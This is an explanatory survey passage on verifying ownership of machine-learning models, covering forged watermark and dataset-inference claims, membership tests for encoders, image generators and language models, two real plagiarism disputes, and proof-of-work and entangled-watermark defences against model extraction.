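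Independent models do not give the answers expected from a copy when the watermark is honest, but a dishonest accuser alters images until they do. She needs no access to the suspect model, which may not exist yet, because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes on altered images. For dataset inference, she alters her "private" images to move them further from her own model's decision boundaries, which also moves them further from other models' boundaries. The judge misses this because he checks when she committed to the evidence and whether it works on the suspect model, but not how she made it.

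Liu and colleagues tested false claims against six schemes on CIFAR-10, ten classes of ImageNet, and CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. A judge upholds a claim only if it reaches a minimum score. When they set that minimum midway between the scores of independent models and those of real copies, every false claim succeeded. They report that one watermark resisted when the minimum was the lowest score of any real copy, and their figures show a second watermark also resisting in one of the CIFAR-10 set-ups. They also falsely claimed the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, which they could reach only through its public interface. An honest dataset inference test on Rekognition scored 0%, showing no trace of their data, but the evidence they had prepared for the false claim scored 99.9%.

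The attack needs little computation. Preparing the images took 9 to 19 minutes on one chip, plus the time to train 2 to 10 helper models. The accuser's model can be less accurate than the one she claims as hers. On CIFAR-10, 75% accuracy was enough to claim a model with 86%. But she needs data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

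Their scores also show a problem with honest dataset inference. On CIFAR-10, the highest score among independent models was 90%, while the lowest among real copies was 72.8%. On the other two datasets, the highest-scoring independent model also scored above the lowest-scoring copy. Any minimum score low enough to catch every copy would therefore have led to an accusation against at least one innocent model.

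Timestamps make false claims harder but not impossible. They prevent an accuser from building evidence around a model that is already public. However, most schemes do not require timestamps, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one.

The proposed remedies mostly give the judge more work. He can generate the test inputs for fingerprints himself once a dispute starts, but for watermarks he would have to generate them for every model in advance, even though few models are ever disputed. Neither approach works for dataset inference, because the accuser can tamper with her training set before the judge sees it. Cryptographic proofs that she followed the procedure don't rule out this tampering either.

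The judge can also train several independent models and reject any evidence that makes them look stolen. This check does apply to dataset inference, and it would also expose honest mistakes. However, an accuser who can file many claims may learn enough about the judge's models to design evidence that passes the check, so Liu and colleagues want the judge to limit claims or charge for them. If the case involves a large language model, the judge would also need the budget to train several of them.

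The suspect can defend against a false claim with adversarial training, the same method that helped the thief. On CIFAR-10, it cut the score of a false watermark claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by about three percentage points. Adversarial training also takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, found a similar weakness in fingerprints that compare two models' outputs. A dishonest accuser can choose images so easy that every good model answers them with high confidence, which makes independent models look alike. With one method, on photographs of dogs, this reduced the average distance between the accuser's model and independent ones from 0.131 to 0.093, which is less than the average distance of 0.108 for real copies. Their fix requires the owner to register a specific pattern of +1s and −1s in advance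 and adjust her test images until her model's outputs produce it. An independent model is unlikely to match a fixed pattern by accident. In their own tests, this stopped every false claim, raised no false alarms and still recognised every copy.

A guilty suspect can fabricate evidence too. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) describes a developer who trains on a watermarked public dataset, then produces counterfeit watermarks to cast doubt on the owner's complaint. Kong and colleagues showed that the developer may also be able to produce a training record that leaves out the disputed example.

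### What the suspect model should be compared with

The false positive rate of a test for training data is how often the test would flag a model if the developer had left the data out and done everything else the same. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider cannot estimate this rate for a commercial model. Researchers can estimate it in a small experiment by training the model many times with and without an example. An outsider does not know the rest of the training set or the exact procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training.

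Accusers therefore use substitutes, and each has a flaw. Some compare their articles with ones published after the model's training data ends. The newer articles mention later events, so a model may treat the two groups differently even if it has seen neither. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date makes the groups more alike. But a developer may have collected a newspaper's site a year before that date. The articles from just before the cutoff were then never in the training set, and the test finds nothing. Developers also sometimes add data from after the official date, so the model may have seen some of the newer articles too.

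Others hold back unpublished drafts for comparison, as Maini and colleagues suggested in 2024 for language models. A finished article usually reads differently from its drafts, and publishing it changes what else is on the web. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because so many other people have written about Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

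They identify three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. The first is a random canary, a meaningless string that the owner hides in her text before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper picks one code at random from 1,000 and hides it in the source of a web page. If the developer never used the page, the model has no reason to prefer that code to the other 999, so the chance that it ranks among the model's ten most likely codes is at most 1%. In general,

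$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible codes and $k$ is the lowest rank that counts as a detection. This holds for any model and any training set, provided that the choice of code influenced nothing else on the web. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order relies on the same kind of randomness.

The second is a watermark in the text itself. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then writes with slightly more green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also favours green words. In one of their examples, a passage that should contain about 9 green words has 28, which would happen by chance with a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-14}$. They cite work in which detection succeeded with only 5% of the training text watermarked.

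The third is verbatim extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage from a short prompt. Reproducing two or three sentences of a particular news article is evidence that the model trained on it, because a vast number of other continuations would be equally plausible. Any model would continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", so that output doesn't count as evidence. The false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts the accuser tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count those continuations exactly, so this argument is less rigorous than the one for canaries. But unlike the other two, it doesn't require the owner to prepare anything before publishing.

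The same reasoning suggests a fix for dataset inference. An owner could set aside a random part of her private images before training and use them for the comparison instead of a public test set. An independent model should treat the two groups alike, even if its own training data closely resembled hers. Her images are also unpublished, so the Harry Potter problem does not arise. But she has to set the images aside before training, which makes the method less useful for models already in use.

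### How many innocent models a 1% test flags

Suppose an owner scans 20,000 models on a public website, 40 of which are copies of hers, using a test that catches 80% of copies and flags 1% of independent models. She would flag 32 copies and about 200 independent models, so only about 14% of her accusations would be correct.

A second test with the same error rates would leave about 26 copies and 2 innocent models flagged, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both tests use the same unrepresentative public images, the second may flag most of the 200 innocent models again. If she tests a model because other evidence already makes theft as likely as not, a single positive result raises the probability of theft to about 99%.

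*LiteGuard* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting, recommends treating a match as a reason to run further tests, gather other kinds of evidence and, if necessary, seek a ruling from a third party. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more copies.

### Evidence in two real disputes

In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, announced Llama3-V, an image-and-text model. On Hugging Face, a user called pzc163 accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two models had the same structure and configuration file, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*.

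The most telling evidence was that Llama3-V, like ModelBest's own model, had the unusual ability to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of Chinese texts written in ink between 475 and 221 BC. ModelBest confirmed this on 2 June (China Daily, 2024). Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, said that his team had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and had never published the data (SHINE, *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*). Llama3-V also made the same errors as ModelBest's model.

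Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June. They conceded that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), they said that a third member, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code and that they had failed to check whether it was original. They also announced that they would withdraw the model. Two of the people responsible had thus admitted the plagiarism within days, so no statistical test was needed to establish it.

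The slips worked much like an unplanned canary. The matching mistakes were meaningful evidence because the data behind them were private and very unusual. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* adds that the differences between the two models' weights followed a bell curve centred near zero, which would fit a copy with a little random noise added. The size of the differences would be better evidence, since differences between unrelated models can also average about zero.

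The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE ended less clearly. Huawei released the 72-billion-weight language model on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, an account called HonestAGI published a paper claiming an "extraordinary correlation" with Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Zhang (2025) reports in TMTPost a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention weights, which control how a model relates words to each other. The unnamed author also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. According to Dunya News' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, the paper concluded that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's instead of training it from scratch, and alleged that Huawei had made false claims about its investment in training.

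The next day, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*, 2025) and said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. In Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledges using other open-source code and says it followed the relevant standards. The Decoder noted that the HonestAGI analysis had disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site where it first appeared. These reports contain an accusation and a denial, but no independent finding.

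The copyright notice shows that Huawei reused some code, which Huawei does not dispute, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. The correlation of 0.927 does concern the weights, but it means little until somebody measures the correlation for many pairs of models known to be unrelated. If such pairs often reach 0.9, Huawei's score is not evidence of copying. Huawei could have answered the accusation more directly by letting an outsider repeat part of the training run from its checkpoints.

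## Dataset inference for encoders, image generators and language models

The classifier test measures how far an image lies from a model's decision boundaries, but many newer models have no such boundaries. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, a language model predicts the next word, and an image generator produces a picture. For each type, researchers still compared private examples with similar unseen ones, but looked for a new signal to replace the distance.

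With language models and image generators, the question also changed from whether a company copied a model to whether it trained on someone's work. The accuser is usually a writer, publisher or photographer who has never trained a model.

### Encoders

An encoder learns from unlabelled data to turn an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a representation. In contrastive learning, a common method, the trainer makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it in different places, and adjusts the encoder until both versions get nearly the same representation. By 2022, companies such as Cohere and OpenAI were selling access to encoders. Queries to an encoder return hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of one label, so a thief learns more from each one.

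Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, replaced the distance to a boundary with a measure of how typical a representation is. An arbitrator splits the owner's private training images into two parts. He runs the first part through the suspect encoder and fits a density model to the representations, which describes where they tend to fall. The team used a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell-shaped clouds that each have their own centre and spread, with 10 clouds for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 50 for ImageNet. The arbitrator then compares the average log-likelihood of the remaining training images ($D_{P1}$) with that of unseen test images ($D_N$):

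$$u_P = \frac{1}{|D_{P1}|}\sum_{x \in D_{P1}} \log p(f(x)), \qquad u_N = \frac{1}{|D_N|}\sum_{x \in D_N} \log p(f(x))$$

$f(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ and $p$ is the density model. Suppose each representation were a single number, and the density model fitted to the first part of the training images were a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Another training image at 2.5 would have a log-likelihood of −1.04, and a test image at 4 would have −2.92. If the encoder learned from the owner's data, directly or through a copy, $u_P$ should be higher than $u_N$. A t-test at the 5% significance level compares the two.

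In the experiments, the thieves sent images to the owner's encoder and trained a copy to give the same representations. They used up to 50,000 queries against the CIFAR-10 and SVHN encoders and up to 250,000 against the ImageNet encoder. The table gives the p-values. STL-10 is another collection of photographs.

| Suspect encoder | Owner's data: CIFAR-10 | Owner's data: SVHN | Owner's data: ImageNet |
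|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own | $6 \times 10^{-82}$ | $3 \times 10^{-125}$ | $6 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Copied with SVHN images | 0.040 | $6 \times 10^{-41}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Copied with CIFAR-10 images | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Copied with STL-10 images | 0.010 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Copied with ImageNet images | 0.006 | 0.010 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
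| Independent, trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.075 |
| Independent, trained on SVHN or CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The test recognised every copy at the 5% threshold. The evidence was strongest when the thief queried with the owner's own training images, which a real thief seldom has. All the independent encoders had trained on a different dataset from the owner's, so they were easy to tell apart from copies. The experiment did not include the harder case on which the classifier test had failed, a competitor's model trained on different photographs of the same kind.

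Dziedzic and colleagues report that p-values fall as the thief uses more queries, because the copy gets better, but their figures don't fall steadily. For copies of the ImageNet encoder made with CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was 0.003 at 9,000 queries, about $10^{-20}$ at 10,000, 0.09 at 30,000 and $10^{-4}$ at 50,000. Going from 9,000 to 10,000 queries can hardly have improved the copy enough to explain such a drop, so chance probably plays a large part in any single result.

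A thief can disguise a copy by shuffling or rescaling the numbers in each representation, or by adding zeros. The p-values stayed below 0.01 in all nine tests of these disguises. The arbitrator fits a new density model for each suspect encoder, so a disguise that changes every image's representation in the same way hardly affects the comparison. Comparing two encoders' representations directly is more fragile. Shuffling reduced the average similarity between one copy's representations and the SVHN owner's from 0.69 to 0.003.

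Under the protocol, the arbitrator pools all the owner's images and splits them at random into a training set and a private comparison set. Dziedzic and colleagues did this for SVHN because its published training and test sets differ. The comparison set must be put aside before training, so this method can't be used for an encoder already in service.

The test in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* also corrects for differences between the two groups of images, but afterwards. An encoder gives more similar representations to different crops of an image it has trained on. The owner measures this similarity for her published images and for unpublished ones, first on the suspect encoder and then on a "shadow" encoder that she has trained without the published images. If her published images are just easier, both encoders should show the gap. From the suspect encoder,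 she needs only the representations that its interface returns. She needs about 1,300 images, or 0.1% of the ImageNet training set, compared with the 200,000 that Dziedzic and colleagues used.

### Why tests on single texts looked reliable

Before 2024, several teams reported that they could tell whether a language model had trained on a particular passage. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) attributed much of this success to the choice of comparison texts. The paper examined Min-K% Prob, which scores a passage by the words to which the model gave the lowest probability. Any model would predict "Paris" after "the capital of France is", so easily predicted words are weak evidence that it has seen the passage.

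The original test of Min-K% Prob used Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which the models had trained on, and articles from after 2023, which they could not have seen. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Min-K% Prob scored about 0.7. The Pythia models allowed a fairer test, because their training data, a public collection called the Pile, comes with a validation set that the models never saw. On Wikipedia passages from the training and validation sets, the AUC was close to 0.5. Across random samples of the Pile, it ranged from 0.4 to 0.7.

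Maini and colleagues then replaced the pre-2023 training articles with Wikipedia articles from the validation set. The models had seen neither group, but the AUC was still 0.7 because the method was detecting the age of the articles.

### Combining 52 weak signals

They also tried other membership tests on the 20 parts of the Pile, which range from scientific papers to web pages. None worked throughout. Replacing words with synonyms and watching how much the model's predictions worsened gave a good signal on philosophy papers and a worse than random one on medical abstracts. Their method therefore calculates 52 scores for each passage and learns which of them matter for the collection in dispute. Many of the scores overlap. They include:

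- how well the model predicts the passage, overall or for its least predictable words
- how much the prediction worsens after small changes, such as typos, deleted words or different capital letters
- how the prediction compares with that of another model that is unlikely to have seen the passage
- how the prediction compares with the size of the passage after ordinary file compression

The author supplies published passages, which the developer may have used, and private ones that nobody outside could have seen. An arbiter fits a linear regression to half of each group, labeling published passages 0 and private ones 1. The arbiter then applies the regression to the other half and runs a t-test on its predictions.

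An author, unlike the owner of a classifier, has no model of their own for training the scoring regression. The regression therefore learns from the suspect model's responses and will use any difference between the two groups, whether or not training caused it.

For Pythia with 12 billion weights, the test gave p-values below 0.1 on all 20 parts of the Pile, often below $10^{-30}$. About 100 passages were enough for more than half of the parts, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. As a control, Maini and colleagues compared two halves of the validation set, and no p-value fell below 0.1.

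A limit of 10% sounds lax, but the way they combined results makes it stricter. They repeated the test with ten random splits and calculated

$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i)$$

If any one of the ten p-values is above 0.1, so is the combined value. If all ten are equal, each has to be below about 0.0105 for the combined value to be below 0.1. The same formula makes the control easier to pass, because ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40. The control suggests that false accusations are rare when the two groups come from the same source, but it can't show how often they happen when an author's private texts differ from the published ones.

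### Image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer mixes random noise into an image and teaches the model to predict the noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad L = \lVert \epsilon - f(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $f$ is the model and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ rises. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The model should predict the noise slightly better on images it was trained on. The difference is clearest around step 100, because the noise is easy to predict for any image when there is less of it, and too hard to predict when there is much more.

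Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024), in *CDI*, tried four existing single-image tests on eight diffusion models. At a false positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would recognise 1% of the training images, the best result on any model was 5.6%, and the average for each test was between 1% and 2.2%. Earlier studies reported better results partly because they used small models that overfit, and partly because they took the unseen images from a different collection than the training images. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the same two explanations.

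Dubiński and colleagues added three signals. They measured the loss at ten noise levels instead of one. They erased the 20% of the image's internal representation that most affects the loss and measured how well the model restored it. This was the most useful addition. They also adjusted the noisy image to lower the loss and recorded how far the loss fell. A logistic regression combines all the signals into one score per image, and a t-test compares the scores of published and unpublished images. For one model, the new signals reduced the number of published images needed from 20,000 to 2,000.

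The number of published images the test required varied widely between models. For a generator trained on COCO, a collection of 80,000 captioned photographs, the test needed as few as 70 to reach a p-value below 1%. For five models trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, it needed between 1,000 and 6,000. The test still worked for some models when the developer had used only a fifth of the disputed images, if the owner supplied enough of them.

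Dubiński and colleagues took the arithmetic mean of the p-values from many trials, which is more cautious than the harmonic mean used for classifiers in 2021.

Their evidence on false accusations is weaker. When the developer had used none of the disputed images, the p-values averaged 0.38 to 0.40 over 1,000 trials, but an average does not show how many trials fell below 1%. A test that gave 0.001 in a fifth of the trials and 0.5 in the rest would also average 0.40, and it would wrongly accuse one developer in five. Both groups in this control came from the models' test images, so, as with the Pile, it could not detect a mismatch between published and unpublished work.

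### What the accuser has to supply

The published experiments had convenient access and convenient data. The table lists what each test used.

| | Encoders (Dziedzic and colleagues) | Language models (Maini and colleagues) | Image generators (Dubiński and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect model | Full access, through an arbitrator | The loss on each passage | Noise predictions at chosen steps |
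| Examples from the disputed data | 50,000 to 200,000 images | About 100 to 1,000 passages | 70 to 6,000 images |
| Comparison data | Test images from the same source | As many private passages, such as drafts | As many unpublished images |
| Limit for an accusation | 5% | 10%, after combining ten splits | 1% |

The image-generator figures apply when the owner has full access to the model. With only its noise predictions, the owner needs about a third more images on average. A public website that returns only finished pictures provides neither kind of access, so in practice a court would have to order access.

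The comparison data are often harder to get. A photographer with 6,000 published images would need 6,000 unreleased ones of the same kind. Zhang, Das and colleagues objected in 2024 that drafts are a poor substitute for finished work, and some of the test's inventors soon showed that it takes little to make the test give wrong results.

### One blogger, two random piles

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled blog posts by a single author on related topics and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group, then ran the 2024 test with the second as the disputed posts and the third as the private comparison. The model had not been trained on either of these, so the test should have been inconclusive. Instead, it falsely indicated training on the disputed posts every time, with a p-value of 0.002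 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took 10 to 25.

The two groups differed so little that a small language model trained to tell them apart reached an AUC of only 52% to 59%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to subject matter, since each post has its own topic and vocabulary, and more passages per post make the contrast larger. The t-test probably made the problem worse by counting 25 passages from one post as separate pieces of evidence, even though they resemble each other. A dishonest author could get the same verdict on purpose by handing over private texts that differ from the published ones.

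Their remedy is to generate the comparison texts. They cut the disputed texts into snippets and train a generator on some of them to complete a text from its beginning. The generator then writes new endings for the other snippets, and the arbiter compares these with the real endings. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the author's work did not help, because a classifier could spot the paraphrases almost perfectly (an AUC of 99%), partly from words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

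Small differences remain between the real and generated endings, so the arbiter trains two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's membership signals. If the suspect model was not trained on the real endings, its signals should not improve the second classifier, and a statistical test checks whether they do. Zhao and colleagues report high confidence on actual training data and few false accusations. The method depends on the text classifier detecting every difference that affects the suspect model's signals. In the blog experiment, a classifier barely detected a difference that was large enough to make the original test give a wrong result.

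*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the matching problem for some collections. Web text and program code often contain random strings, such as shortened web addresses and the hashes that identify files. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format for comparison, so the originals work like canaries even though nobody planted them. The method doesn't suit most novels, which contain no such strings, but a collection of software documentation may contain thousands.

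### Interfaces that return only text

Many commercial interfaces return words without probabilities, which rules out the 2024 test unless the developer cooperates. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the model's answers, but the test fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the disputed samples. The paper argues that dataset inference is not meant for such cases, but a publisher might still need it if a strict quality filter removed most of its archive before training.

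*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) uses fine-tuning, which some developers sell as a service. The accuser fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed data and measures how much its answers change on the rest. The change is larger if the original model was trained on that data. This also works on models behind an interface if the developer lets customers fine-tune them, but a developer who expects an accusation could refuse to allow it.

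### Larger models, repeated data and distilled copies

Maini and colleagues ran their test on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same collection of text. It worked better on the larger models because they memorise more. But developers usually train larger models on more data, which weakens the trace each example leaves.

In the linear theory behind dataset inference, the number of examples an owner needs grows in proportion to the training set, and results from image generators roughly fit this. For a generator called U-ViT, an owner needed 200 published images when the model had trained on COCO and 3,000 when a version of it had trained on ImageNet. That is 15 times as many images for a training set 16 times as large, though the two versions differ in other ways, so the close match may be luck. If the proportion held for a training set of a billion images,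 an owner would need more than two million, which a large picture agency has but an individual artist does not.

Dataset inference gives stronger evidence when the training data contains duplicates. With only 500 passages, Maini and colleagues got lower p-values on Pythia models trained on data with duplicates than on models trained after the duplicates had been removed. Many developers remove duplicates to save computation and protect privacy, so an author's best evidence may come from text copied so widely that several versions remain after deduplication.

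A model trained on another model's outputs is harder to test, because it may never have seen the disputed data. The encoder results suggest that some signal survives. The owner's CIFAR-10 encoder gave a p-value of $6 \times 10^{-82}$, and copies of it gave p-values between $9 \times 10^{-7}$ and 0.04.

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) considers a developer who uses this route deliberately. He fine-tunes a teacher model on leaked conversations between doctors and patients, trains the released model on the teacher's outputs with the help of ChatGPT-style conversations, and claims that all his data were synthetic. The proposed audit looks for the style of the leaked data instead of traces of single examples. Of the eight characteristic words listed for the distilled model, seven are also listed for the leaked conversations, including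 "ChatDoctor", and three for the synthetic ones. "ChatDoctor" is unusual enough to be good evidence, but "symptoms" and "consult" are not, because a model trained on any medical conversations would use them too.

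## Making extraction slower or traceable

An owner can use dataset inference only once she suspects a particular model, so she has nothing to test if the thief never releases his copy. Papernot's group in Toronto also worked on defences that act earlier. One makes the thief spend computing time on every answer he gets from the model, and another plants a watermark that he copies along with the model.

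### A puzzle before every answer

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that requires users to solve a puzzle before they receive the answer to a query. The puzzle leaves the answers unchanged, whereas older defences returned less detail, added errors or gave wrong answers to suspicious queries.

The puzzle is HashCash, a proof-of-work scheme that Bitcoin adopted for mining. The server sends a random string, and the user must guess endings until the hash of the whole string starts with a given number of zero bits. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of guesses, so 20 zeros take about a million guesses on average. The server checks the solution with a single hash.

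The difficulty depends on how much the user's queries have revealed. To estimate this, the team used PATE, a method from privacy research. The owner splits her training data into 50 or 250 parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the class of every image a user sends, and the method adds random noise to the vote counts. The query's privacy cost depends on how likely the noise is to change the winner:

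$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $n_{i^*}$ is the number of votes for the winning class, $n_i$ is the number for another class, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The function erfc falls from 1 at zero to almost nothing above 2. With 250 teachers and $\sigma = 10$, the chance is practically zero if they vote 240 to 10 and about 24% if they vote 130 to 120.

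An image similar to the training data usually gets a nearly unanimous vote, so no single part of the data has much effect on the result. An unusual image splits the vote and gets a high privacy cost. The teachers vote only to set this cost, and the owner's ordinary model answers the query.

The owner then compares each user's total information leakage with the total she would expect from an ordinary customer after the same number of queries. If the difference is $x$, the time the puzzle should take grows as $a^x$, with $a$ set to 1.0075 in the experiments. A difference of 100 makes $a^x$ about 2, and a difference of 1,000 makes it about 1,760. The formula uses the absolute difference, so it also slows a user whose queries reveal less than expected.

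### Who is slowed down

The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy. The simulated ordinary user sends random images of the kind the model was built for. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the model's answers.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
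| Thief with photographs from CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Thief with synthetic images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Thief with CIFAR-10 photographs and a better training method | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

Ordinary users waited 23% longer on CIFAR-10, 14% longer on handwritten digits and 3% longer on house numbers, all well below the doubling the team would accept. The thief with unrelated photographs needed 174 times as long, but that was still only one day on one computer for a copy with 88% accuracy. The paper's summary cites slowdowns of up to 100 times, but the thief with synthetic images was slowed only 5 to 19 times across the three datasets.

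The last thief made the best copy, and the puzzles barely slowed the theft. The thief used MixMatch, which trains on labelled and unlabelled images together, and so needed few answers from the model. The queries also drew easy puzzles because they looked like a customer's. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that a thief may be unable to collect enough images of the right kind. That would protect a model for rare medical scans better than one for everyday photographs.

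The same calculation also gives the hard puzzles meant for thieves to honest customers who send a classifier photographs unlike its training data. The experiments did not include such customers. Working out the privacy cost also raised the owner's computing time for 64 images from 0.25 to 1.03 seconds on CIFAR-10 and to 2.17 seconds on house numbers, and the owner must first train the teachers.

Another experiment tested an attacker who knows how hard a puzzle each query will trigger and sends only the queries with the easiest puzzles. In one version, which set the difficulty by comparing each query with the nearest training images, the attacker used ImageNet photographs to copy the house-number model. The puzzles lengthened the querying only from 219 to 254 seconds, and the copy reached 88.3% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same strategy still took more than 38 hours.

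### Many accounts

The puzzle's difficulty depends on each user's total, so the server has to know who the user is. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that a thief with many accounts still has to solve puzzles on every one. However, difficulty grows exponentially with the total, so splitting queries across accounts is worthwhile. If a thief's queries would put one account 1,000 above the expected total, spreading them over ten accounts puts each about 100 above it and makes the final puzzles roughly 800 times easier.

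They suggest pricing each query separately, regardless of who sends it, so that opening a new account would not lower the price. They left building and testing this to future work. Per-query pricing would not hinder a thief who has suitable photographs, because that thief's queries are cheap from any account.

### Why ordinary watermarks disappear

A watermark does not slow the thief, but it lets the owner recognise his copy. Ordinary watermarks often fail after extraction, and Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explained why with a very small network. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if their sum is above 1. The owner also trains it to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in normal use. Her network computes

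$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

where $R$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and a result above zero means "yes". For ordinary inputs this simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, as it should. For the watermark input (0.5, −1) it gives 0.5, so the answer is "yes".

A thief who queries the network with ordinary inputs and trains a copy gets roughly

$$0.96R(x_1) + 1.08R(x_2) - 1$$

The copy almost always agrees with the original on ordinary inputs, but it gives −0.52 on (0.5, −1), so the answer is "no" and the watermark is gone.

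Larger networks tend to learn the watermark separately from the main task. In a network with 32 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, watermarked images activated fewer units than ordinary images did, and the units were different.

### Tying the mark to the task

Jia and colleagues' remedy is to make the network use the same units for both. The owner picks a source class and a target class, for example "1" and "9", adds a small white square to some images of a 1, and labels them as 9s. During training she also rewards the network for representing these marked images in the same way as genuine 9s. She measures how well the two groups mix with the soft nearest neighbour loss:

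$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\, y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / T}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the network's internal representation of image $i$, $y_i$ is its group (marked or genuine), and $T$ sets how much distant images count. The fraction is the share of an image's closeness to other images that comes from its own group. Suppose a marked image has one marked neighbour at a squared distance of 1 and one genuine 9 at a squared distance of 4, with $T = 1$. The share is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If the genuine 9 moves to a squared distance of 1, the share falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. A high loss means that the groups are mixed, so the owner trains the network to increase this loss while keeping the ordinary classification loss low.

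In the test, the thief had the owner's training images but not their labels. He used the owner's model to label them and trained a copy on the result. The table shows how often the copy gave the watermark's answer, minus how often an unmarked model does. The last column shows how much accuracy the owner's model lost compared with a model carrying an ordinary watermark.

| Data and model | Ordinary watermark in the copy | Entangled watermark in the copy | Accuracy lost (points) |
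|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
| Spoken commands | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 |

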